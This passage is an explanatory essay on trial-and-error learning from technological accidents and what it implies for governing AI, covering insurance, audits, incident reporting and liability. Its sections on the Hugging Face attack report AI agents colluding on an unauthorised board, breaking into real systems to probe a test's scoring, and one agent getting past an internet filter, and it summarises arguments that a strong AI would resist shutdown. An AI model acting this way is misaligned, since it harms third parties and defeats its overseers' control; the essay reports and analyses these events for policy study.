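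Wildavsky also argued that richer societies were generally safer, because they could afford better houses and hospitals, and that they became rich partly by trying new things. He distinguished anticipation, or preventing a particular danger, from resilience, the ability to recover from whatever happens. A town that knows its river floods every spring should build a wall, but if it has no idea what will go wrong next, it may do better to keep some money in reserve.

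Electric wiring fits Wildavsky's argument well, since insurers learned from fires and improved the rules without banning electricity. Asbestos is a poor fit because society learned only after many more people had been exposed, and greater national wealth could not remove the fibres from their lungs. Wildavsky and Collingridge both distrusted prediction, but Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes would be easy to correct, while Wildavsky was more confident that people could cope with mistakes once they happened.

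The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If the precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm, it also forbids many precautions. In 1976, officials risked causing nerve disease by vaccinating and allowing an epidemic by not vaccinating, so a strict version of the principle would have forbidden both choices. Sunstein argued that the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They may imagine a drug's side effects and forget the patients who would go without it.

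Defenders reply that few people want such a strict rule. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting the principle to choices where nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, one option might end in catastrophe, and people would gain relatively little by taking that option instead of a safer one. Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, argued in 2014 that the standard of evidence used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. Sunstein accepted a narrower principle of his own for catastrophic risks.

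These replies answer the charge of incoherence, but people still have to judge how much they would lose by being cautious. This judgment was fairly easy when the United States banned most CFC sprays, because manufacturers could use pumps instead. Sunstein's objection has little force there, but it matters much more for a new drug, since a sick patient may have no substitute.

### When people can learn from accidents

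Wildavsky was right about wiring and wrong about asbestos, and the difference lies in what people must do to learn from an accident. They have to survive it, notice the harm, find the cause and then correct it. Trial and error therefore works well only under four conditions:

- Losses are bounded, so that the worst likely accident leaves enough people and resources to try again.
- Harm is visible soon, before many more people are exposed.
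- Harm is traceable, so that investigators can connect it to its cause.
- The decision is reversible, so that people can stop the exposure and the harm does not continue for long afterwards.

The last three conditions are partly about time. If people take *T* years to trace the cause after harm appears and *C* years to bring it under control, exposure keeps growing throughout:

growth in exposure before control = 2^((L + T + C)/d)

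In the earlier illustration, exposure doubled every five years, so it grew sixteenfold in the 20 years before anyone fell ill. If doctors then need five years to identify the dust and the government needs another ten to control it, exposure doubles seven times in 35 years and grows 128-fold. If people can notice, trace and correct a fault all within a year, exposure grows by only about 15%.

Collingridge's definition of an easily corrected decision includes small losses, quick discovery and quick correction. Tracing harm to its cause should be listed separately because people can see harm for years without knowing what causes it, as with lung cancer in asbestos workers who smoked.

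| Case | Bounded? | Visible soon? | Traceable? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Yes, one boat at a time | Yes | Yes, after experiments | Yes |
| House wiring | Yes, usually one building | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Cars | Each crash, but not the yearly total | Yes | Usually | Slowly, because people depend on them |
| Leaded petrol | No, it reached whole populations | No | Only by careful measurement | Partly, since exposure fell but some damage lasted |
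| Asbestos | No, it spread through many trades | No | Mesothelioma yes, lung cancer with difficulty | Slowly, because it stays in lungs and buildings |
| CFCs | No, they affected the whole planet | No | Yes, by atmospheric measurement | Slowly, over decades |

These judgements are rough, and people can sometimes improve a technology's place in the table. Inspectors can look for early signs of disease, and a government can limit sales until the first users have had time to fall ill. If a single accident could end everything, as Teller feared igniting the air would, people have to learn beforehand, through calculation or smaller experiments.

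Meeting the conditions does not guarantee learning. Investigators quickly traced the loss of *Challenger* to its seals, and NASA redesigned the joint. The commission also told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority over safety across the agency. Vaughan reports that NASA created the office but withheld that authority, and that the programmes local safety staff were supposed to check still funded them. In 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart while returning to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had been coming off for years, and the shuttle had returned each time.

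## The comparison in arguments about AI

In 2017, the computer scientist Andrew Ng told audiences that AI was "the new electricity". He meant that it would change almost every industry, as electric power had about a century earlier. Other people later extended the comparison to safety. Some expect AI to become safe as electricity did and would accept accidents along the way, while others reply that electricity became safe because people made strict rules for it.

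Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a similar argument about cars in July 2023. In a passage quoted by the news site OODA Loop, he wrote that the first car crash came soon after the first cars, and that people responded with speed limits, safety standards, licences and drink-driving laws instead of banning cars. He thought AI was still at a stage like the one before cars had seat belts. Fortune (2023) reported that he also mentioned nuclear weapons as something people had feared and then brought under control.

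Gates had the order of events right, but he left out how long they took. Britain introduced its 30 mph limit 39 years after Bridget Driscoll's death, and American federal safety standards came almost 70 years after Henry Bliss's. Both countries could survive learning so slowly because each crash killed only a few people.

### Accepting some accidents

On 2 September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told ministers at a G20 meeting in North Carolina that a country going without AI would be making about as big a mistake as refusing electricity a century ago. According to Infobae's *Altman dijo que usar la IA "no es negociable"* (2026), he first admitted that he was biased because he was defending his own business. He said electricity had also taken time to make safe, but society had moved quickly and people now expect the lights to work. He thought they would take AI for granted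 too within ten years. He also warned that some things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted with some urgency.

Altman went further in an interview that Politico published on 4 October. Asked how he differed from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, he said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. He did not include "the really catastrophic risks", Digital Trends reports. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, collected furious reactions to the remark but left out this exception. Altman also agreed with Amodei's call to slow the development of the most advanced systems.

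The most useful criticism came from the pollster Adam Carlson, who pointed out that Altman had not said which bad things he meant. The phrase could cover a chatbot's bad advice or a week without power in a large city. Unless somebody sets a limit beforehand, nobody can later tell whether an accident was part of the accepted trade-off. The people who are hurt may also have gained little from AI, like the British pedestrians hurt by cars in 1934 whose families had never owned one.

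Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that after a method is invented, companies must still build products and people must reorganise their work around them. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get much benefit from electric motors, since they had to redesign their factories first. If AI also takes decades to spread, people will have time to find its faults in small uses before they rely on it in large ones.

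They also expect ordinary methods, such as monitoring AI, limiting its permissions and adding fail-safes, to keep it under control. They would rather make society resilient, in Aaron Wildavsky's sense, than restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. Such a restriction would create its own danger, since a failure at one organisation could then affect everybody.

Supporters of rapid development add that delay also causes deaths. In a 2023 manifesto quoted by Crooked Timber, the investor Marc Andreessen claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". This may well be true of an AI system that helps doctors find cancers earlier. But a government could let hospitals adopt that system and still slow the training of much more powerful ones, so the benefits of one use do not determine how fast companies should develop all AI.

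### The rules that made electricity and cars safer

In September 2026, the columnist Jennie Ridyard accepted Altman's comparison and used it against him. In The Citizen's *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, she pointed out that South Africans have electricians, circuit breakers and compliance certificates for houses being sold because electricity is dangerous. She argued that if AI is similar, it needs strict regulation too. She complained that the G20 ministers had agreed only to review and adapt their rules when they no longer suited current technology.

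Ridyard also mentioned the damage from burning coal, oil and gas to generate power. Wiring rules could not prevent this damage, and most people did not recognise the danger to the climate until about a century after the first power stations opened. People who say that electricity became safe are usually thinking only of shocks and fires.

The economist John Quiggin made the same kind of argument about cars on Crooked Timber. Replying to Andreessen's comparison with the red flag law, he stressed that the 1935 speed limit worked because the police enforced it, using unmarked cars and issuing more than 75,000 speeding fines in the first full calendar year. He also credited campaigners such as the Pedestrians Association, and argued that governments should pay special attention to people harmed by technologies they did not choose. Australian road deaths fell by two thirds after 1970, but progress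 then slowed. Quiggin attributed this mainly to larger vehicles that regulators had treated favourably.

The history supports Ridyard and Quiggin better than it supports simply waiting for a technology to become safe. Steamboats and cars were already becoming safer per mile, but the improvement sped up after the laws of 1852 and 1966. Still, governments and insurers wrote most of these rules after people had died or buildings had burned. Anyone who argues for regulation only from such cases assumes, as Altman does, that society will survive the accidents from which it learns what rules to make.

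### What Gates said in 2026

By August 2026, Gates no longer thought earlier inventions were a good guide. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) called for a plan to make sure AI's benefits outweigh its harms. In an abridged version, reprinted as *Guest essay*, he wrote that analogies with past innovations "are misleading", because people have no experience of a technology that spreads so fast or can think and move like a human. He was writing mostly about jobs. Americans moved from farm work to office work over several generations, and the new jobs needed human thought, which AI can replace.

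In Weise's *Big Tech downplaying grave AI risks for profit, warns Bill Gates*, Gates said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had shocked him because programming was the subject he knew best. He also complained that companies had passed milestones they once said would call for more caution, such as AI escaping its creators' control.

Gates made his most alarming remark a month later, when he told NBC that AI was "certainly powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths". He was talking about people who use it with ill intent. Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, reported the remark on 25 September, two days before NBC broadcast the interview. Some news reports then mixed it with quotations from a separate interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, in which Gates said that AI could already help a bioterrorist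 to kill hundreds of millions. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, shows which remark came from which interview.

Both remarks are about what AI makes possible, and he attached no probability to either. According to the summary on the page for The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates's Blunt Warning on A.I.* (2026), however, he expects catastrophic cyberattacks and bioterrorism unless the government acts. To judge the claim about bioterrorism, one would want evidence that people with few laboratory skills can make a dangerous pathogen with AI's help, because making one takes more than instructions. Gates has warned about epidemics for years, which is a good reason to listen to him, but it doesn't replace that evidence.

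Gates had stopped using history to predict that AI would turn out well, but he still used older technologies as models for regulation. According to International Business Times Australia's *Bill Gates Calls AI Self-Regulation 'Insane'*, he said that letting AI companies regulate themselves would be like having no drug regulator, no aviation agency and no rules on seat belts. He rejected lawsuits as a substitute because they would mean waiting until somebody had used AI to help kill millions. *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026) reports that he wants an international body with elements of nuclear inspection and aviation regulation.

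In NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026), Gates said that governments may find AI harder to manage than nuclear weapons. Government scientists developed those weapons, so officials could consult people who understood them. Private companies developed AI, and the American government is "playing catch-up", which is another case of institutional ignorance. Gates wants compulsory safeguards and monitoring, and in Știrile ProTV's *Bill Gates avertizează asupra riscurilor IA* he says that they would cost the industry something but not slow it dramatically.

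### Will there be a second try?

Gates is more worried in the short term about people misusing AI than about AI escaping human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, fear loss of control most. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) gives the most forceful argument against learning about AI by trial and error:

1. Engineers do not design an AI part by part, as they would a boiler. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, and nobody can reliably read its aims from those numbers.
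2. Many different aims could produce good behaviour during training, so an AI may behave differently once it has new options.
3. An AI much more capable than people would have a reason to stop them from switching it off, whatever its aims were, and it would probably succeed.
4. People can therefore learn from failures only while AI is too weak to defeat them. Their methods must then work at the first attempt on an AI that is strong enough.

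Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but may be unable to repair in flight. They accept that small accidents teach people something, but they doubt whether lessons from weak systems will still hold for strong ones. Steamboats became safer over decades of explosions, but if the first serious accident with a strong AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to make the technology safer.

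Clara Collier objected in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, that the argument depends on a sudden leap in ability that the book does little to defend. If AI improves gradually, engineers can study systems only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one. The philosopher William MacAskill objected similarly and also doubted that an AI with imperfect aims would necessarily have catastrophic ones. Narayanan and Kapoor question the third step. An AI needs access to money, machines and other systems to do great damage, and they think organisations will rarely give that access to an AI that has not proved reliable in smaller tasks.

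Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that even gradual progress must produce a first system capable of winning, and that this system might behave well until it could win because an earlier attempt would fail. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much people can learn about one system by testing the one before it. Tests have misled people before when conditions changed. Thalidomide seemed safe in rodents but caused birth defects in humans, and weapons scientists badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb they tested in 1954. These examples show that a small step from a familiar case can be larger than experts think, though not that AI tests will mislead anyone. Gradual progress would help engineers a great deal, but only if they use the time to check whether their methods still work.

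### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could attack computer systems. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the test broke into Hugging Face, a real company that stores and shares AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI said it had found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

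METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* that August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

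Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call this a failure of ordinary security, because better isolation would have prevented it. But it also supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since the agents cooperated on a large scale to pursue a high score by means OpenAI had not intended. The attack does not show that the agents had any aim beyond the test, or that they could have resisted being switched off. In September, Gates told NBC that AI could not yet seize computers and resist attempts to shut it down.

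People who study AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an accident bad enough to alert people but small enough for society to recover from. The attack was certainly small enough. Readers can judge whether it changed anyone's behaviour from what the companies stopped and restarted. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Press Trust of India and Reuters.

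| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned training run |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts the large run |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model |
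| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training gets past a filter on its internet access and queries an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stops the run |
| By 25 September | OpenAI says it is pausing all other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models |
| 28 September | News organisations report that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

Osmonbekov counts the September pause as OpenAI's second in less than three months. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites, while Press Trust of India traced it to the escape of 20 September.

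The attack partly worked as a warning. Two leading companies stopped valuable work although no law required them to, which was a better response than NASA's to the burned seals on the shuttle. But the makers of leaded petrol also suspended sales in 1925, then resumed them after a short investigation that settled very little. A pause makes a technology safer only if people use it to correct the fault. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later an agent in training got past its controls. The company noticed this through its monitoring and stopped the run, but its barriers had failed again.

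Some people inside the industry thought the companies were still moving too fast. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Later that month, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei called on the industry to pace its work.

OpenAI has said it will resume training only when it is confident that it has added enough safeguards. It set that condition itself and will decide when it has been met. In the first week of October, President Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo, and KSAT, a Texas television station, reported that New York's city council had questioned people from the AI companies about the risks. The attack and the later escapes have drawn officials' attention, but it is too early to say whether they will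 lead to lasting limits.

### AI and the four conditions

Trial and error works well when losses are limited and harm appears soon, can be traced to its cause and can be reversed. AI can do many kinds of harm, which differ from one another as much as a house fire differs from asbestosis. The table gives rough judgements for five of them.

| Possible harm | Bounded? | Visible soon? | Traceable? | Reversible? |
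|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error in one firm's accounts | Yes | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Agents breaking into computers | Usually | Within days or months | Yes, with good records | Mostly |
| Children's dependence on AI companions | No, it could affect a generation | No | With difficulty | Unknown |
| An epidemic that someone starts with AI's help | No | Within weeks | With difficulty | No |
| An AI that can defeat its operators | No | Perhaps not in time | Perhaps not in time | No |

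Most AI accidents so far have caused limited losses, and people can learn from them as insurers learned from electrical fires. But every copy of an AI model shares the same faults, while a boiler with a bad seam endangered only one boat. A criminal who finds a way to misuse one copy can misuse all the others the same way, but the company that makes the model can also correct every copy on its own computers at once. Car makers had to wait years for old cars to wear out.

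By making an exception for catastrophe, Altman concedes that some losses from AI might have no limit. To guard against those, people would have to establish safety beforehand, as the physicists did by calculation before the first atomic bomb test, but nobody has a comparable calculation for how a powerful AI will behave.

Some harm from AI is visible quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack within days. But that same month, as Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that went back to April. Harm to children could take years to notice. Gates fears that AI companions, which are always available and never get angry, will keep some children from learning to deal with other people. RTVI's *Билл Гейтс*, a Russian-language report on his essay, mentions a Stanford and Carnegie Mellon study that linked heavier, more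 emotional use of such companions to lower well-being. But unhappy people may also be more likely to seek out companions, so the link does not prove that companions cause unhappiness. Researchers had similar difficulty separating the effects of lead from those of poverty.

Even a short delay in correcting a fault matters if use is growing fast. Altman told the G20 ministers that the average person now uses about 100,000 tokens a month (a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word). Infobae reports his estimate that, on the current trend, this would reach 100 billion in six and a half years. That millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, or one every four months. If people took a year to notice, trace and correct a fault, use would grow about eightfold in the meantime, compared with 15% for a technology whose use doubles every five years.

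Altman apologised for the roughness of his figures, and he sells tokens, so he has an interest in expecting people to want more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor could also object that asking a chatbot more questions does not necessarily mean depending on it. But fast growth would weaken their argument that people will have decades to find AI's faults.

AI harm can be unusually easy to trace when a company keeps good records. METR could count the agents' messages and reconstruct much of what they did, whereas investigators never established whose line had killed John Feeks. Gates therefore wants the law to require such records. Gates also argues that a kill switch alone would not stop people from misusing AI, because somebody must first notice the misuse. Engineers can learn from records which agent did what, but perhaps not why its training led it to behave that way. If they don't know why,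 they may block one route out of a test and leave the agents free to find another.

A company can switch off a model on its own computers in minutes, which is much easier than removing asbestos from the walls of a school. But the company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and Gates warns that users can switch off the monitoring built into such models. Switching off also becomes harder as hospitals and banks come to rely on AI, which is the entrenchment Collingridge described. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the public began using it, when stopping was still comparatively easy.

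## Lessons drawn for governing AI, and how far they are applied

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require the largest AI companies to hire independent auditors. Governments and insurers had long used outside inspectors for boilers and wiring, and people who want safer AI have proposed other remedies from the regulation of aviation, drugs and nuclear power. By December 2026, lawmakers had adopted a few of these, mostly in weak forms or in laws that had not yet taken effect.

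### Insurers who set safety terms

New York's fire insurers wrote wiring rules in 1881 because they had to pay for the fires. An AI insurer could likewise test a company's AI agents before covering them, charge more for risky uses and insist on good records. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely a system is to make errors. Rune Kvist, who used to work at Anthropic, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of the start-ups in this market.

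Insurers price some AI losses but offer little cover. The reinsurer Munich Re sells policies of up to $50 million against errors by AI models. Specialist insurers put the biggest AI companies' potential liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have an interest in a high estimate, but $50 million would pay only 0.5% of a $10 billion claim.

Other insurers are preparing to exclude AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The broadest stops a business's general liability policy from covering injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any use of AI by anyone, according to National Law Review's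 *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

It is less clear how many businesses have lost cover. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quoted a lawyer who had seen more insurers ask regulators for permission to use the exclusions but did not know how many would use them. By September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) put the number of policies with an exclusion in the thousands. Most policies probably still do not mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks come under policies that neither promise to cover AI nor exclude it.

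An exclusion leaves a business to pay for its own AI losses, which gives it some reason to be careful. But no insurer inspects its systems or tells it what went wrong elsewhere, so exclusions do little of what fire insurers did to make wiring safer. They are closer to the refusals to cover linemen and asbestos workers. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called the exclusions a "backward step" and told insurers that it would advise clients to buy cover elsewhere. It also complained that exclusions will cause disputes, which is plausible, though Marsh acts for the buyers of insurance.

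Insurers also have a good reason to hesitate to cover AI. Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It should expect to pay about $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. Mill fires were close to this case, because a fire in one mill seldom spread to the others an insurer covered. But if all 1,000 firms use the same AI model and their losses come from a single fault in it, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average is the same, but that one year could bankrupt the insurer.

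### Independent tests and standards

The steamboat law of 1838 failed partly because inspectors got their fees from the boat owners and had no standard to apply. An AI audit can have the same faults.

The Illinois law, SB 315, covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, from January 2028 these companies must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it. Each company therefore pays its own auditor and writes much of the standard itself, including how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Even an honest auditor might have to approve a company whose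 framework commits it to very little, as long as the company follows it.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that large accounting firms and small specialist ones could do the work. He addressed who could do the audits but not what they should measure, which was TechNet's concern. American lawmakers required boiler inspections before inspectors had a common code, which came in 1914–15.

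The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page that six companies signed voluntarily. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they are to check.

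Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is still a good one, because a fire insurer had to pay if an approved fitting failed, whereas an AI auditor that misses a fault may lose only its reputation. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, attributes to Stein and colleagues a proposal to let private firms audit a company's management and security under public supervision, while a government body tests the most dangerous AI abilities itself.

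### Reporting and investigating incidents

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly hit the same ridge after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction. United warned only its own pilots, and nobody passed the warning to TWA's. Similarly, the warning about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse failed to reach Three Mile Island.

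Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate pilots. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A separate agency investigates crashes. It cannot fine anyone, and lawyers cannot use its conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to hide what happened.

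In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) credit regulation with making flying more than 1,000 times safer. They put the risk of a fatal accident at 1 in 25,000 departures in the United States and Canada in 1959, and at 1 in 29 million in the United States or the EU in recent years. Jet engines, radar and flight simulators also helped, and these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from reporting.

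For AI, Ortega proposes a similar system and suggests that companies decide beforehand which events they will report. SB 315 will require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a controlled test and makes catastrophe materially more likely. The law may not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July, which was the kind of near miss that pilots report to NASA. Nobody died, and OpenAI could argue that its agents were still in a test, although they had broken out of it.

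Reports are also useless unless somebody reads them, as the NRC found at Three Mile Island. The United States has no equivalent of air-crash investigators for AI. METR investigated the July attack, but no law gave it the power to demand evidence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new group in Congress, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to use its members' contacts to assess the causes of incidents. That could keep politicians informed, but it is a poor substitute for trained investigators.

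### Proof of safety before release

Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because the manufacturer had to show that the drug was safe. Nuclear regulators make a similar demand, and Wasil, Clymer and colleagues want to extend it to AI. Their "affirmative safety" proposal would require developers to show that their work keeps certain risks below limits set in advance.

Nuclear engineers can attempt this because they can estimate how often a chain of failures will occur:

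accidents per year = how often trouble starts × P(first safeguard fails) × P(second safeguard fails, given that the first has)

Suppose a reactor's main pumps stop once every two years, the backup fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the operators then fail to recover once in 20. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.05 gives 0.000025 accidents a year, or one in 40,000 years. The NRC's benchmark for severe core damage is one in 10,000 years per reactor, so this chain of failures would account for a quarter of the benchmark rate, and other chains could account for the rest.

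The estimate depends on the last term. If the event that disables the backup also misleads the operators, the second safeguard might fail every time, which would make accidents 20 times as frequent. For AI, nobody has reliable figures for any of the terms. A capable AI agent might also get around several safeguards for the same reason, so engineers cannot assume that they fail independently.

Critics can therefore object that a strict demand for proof would amount to a ban. Drug regulation also delayed some useful medicines. A regulator could instead ask for evidence on narrower questions, such as whether a model helps untrained people make a pathogen. By December 2026, no American law required a company to get approval before releasing a model. In June, the president had ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine frontier models before their release. Leadership Now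 Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the release of models that pose a risk of catastrophe. This authority would be weaker than Kelsey's power to withhold approval until a company supplied the evidence, because the government would have to find the danger itself.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz's review covers a much wider range of nuclear comparisons. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works on AI and nuclear subjects, read their titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up their reference lists. She kept 43 works that drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions to offer lessons for AI. She left out those that hardly engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only wanted to extend existing treaties or laws to particular uses of AI. She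 sorted the 43 into four groups:

- **Early development.** These works study the years around the first atomic bomb. Ord argues from Soviet spying on the bomb project that secrecy would give a leading AI company very little extra time for safety research.
- **International security.** Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence to AI. They suggest that rival countries could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by being able to sabotage each other's systems.
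- **International institutions.** Many authors consider a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Some would control advanced computer chips as governments control uranium.
- **Domestic safety rules.** These works borrow from the regulation of nuclear power and other high-risk industries, and Hatz describes the group as quite optimistic.

According to these works, the comparison with nuclear technology has many limits. Software is much harder to detect and count than uranium, and private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research. AI also has many ordinary uses and changes quickly. Hiroshima convinced governments of the danger of nuclear weapons, but they do not agree on how dangerous AI is. The chip proposal also has a gap, because once somebody releases a trained model, others can run it without the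 chips needed to train it.

Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful because it provides ideas such as deterrence, helps people avoid repeating plans that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One plan that failed was the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues infer from this that other countries will distrust any AI treaty that makes one country's lead permanent.

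Her argument is reasonable, but her method favours it, because researchers who thought the comparison was useless had little reason to write anything that met her conditions for inclusion. The review is a good guide to what people have proposed, but it cannot show whether the proposals would work.

### Liability

By Calabresi's principle, the developer should bear the cost of many AI accidents, because it can usually prevent them most cheaply.

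Liability works badly when the harm could be greater than everything the company owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the owners can lose at most $50 billion, so their expected loss is only $0.5 billion. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the danger would prevent five times its cost in expected damage, but the owners would lose money by paying for it.

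Congress set liability rules for nuclear power in 1957. Reactor owners had to buy private insurance, the government promised to pay damages beyond what the insurance covered, and the law capped the total. Trout examines nuclear liability law as a model for liability in catastrophic AI accidents. Such a system ensures that victims receive some money, but the cap and the government's promise give the industry less reason to be careful. Some people in the AI industry have already asked for this kind of government support.

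People are suing AI companies under existing law, including over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. SB 315 gives them no new right to sue, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, which is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to all the law's requirements and much less for the largest. From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply a separate directive that treats software as a product and lets people injured by defective AI claim compensation without proving negligence.

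### Preparing rules before an accident

Congress could pass Kefauver's drug law soon after the thalidomide story broke because the bill already existed. But because the bill predated the story, its main requirement did not address the danger that prompted Congress to pass it. After an accident, officials have little time to write new rules, so they tend to adopt whatever proposal is ready.

Interested parties also recognize when deaths create an opening for regulation. Edison used the deaths in New York to argue for banning his competitor's current. Zaidi and Dafoe, in one of the works Hatz reviewed, describe a similar opening between 1944 and 1951, when governments seriously discussed giving up control of atomic weapons, before Cold War rivalry ended it.

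The AI accidents of 2026 may have created another opening for legislation. In an exit poll at the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Several proposals are ready, including the FRONTIER Act. Two members of the House introduced it on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, though they had surely begun drafting it before the disclosure.

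Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that that bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Technology companies had long wanted such a limit. In November, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would leave stronger state laws in force. The trade group CCIA argues that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. Its better argument is that a company may struggle to follow 50 different laws.

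Rules written in advance can also prepare people for a different accident from the one that happens. This is less likely with general powers to inspect records, question staff and stop a release, because officials can use them whatever goes wrong.

### What the laws apply and leave out

The EU's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers of the four measures below. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate those models, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand documents, test models and ask a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20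 billion in yearly sales could owe up to $600 million, 200 times the maximum Illinois penalty for one violation.

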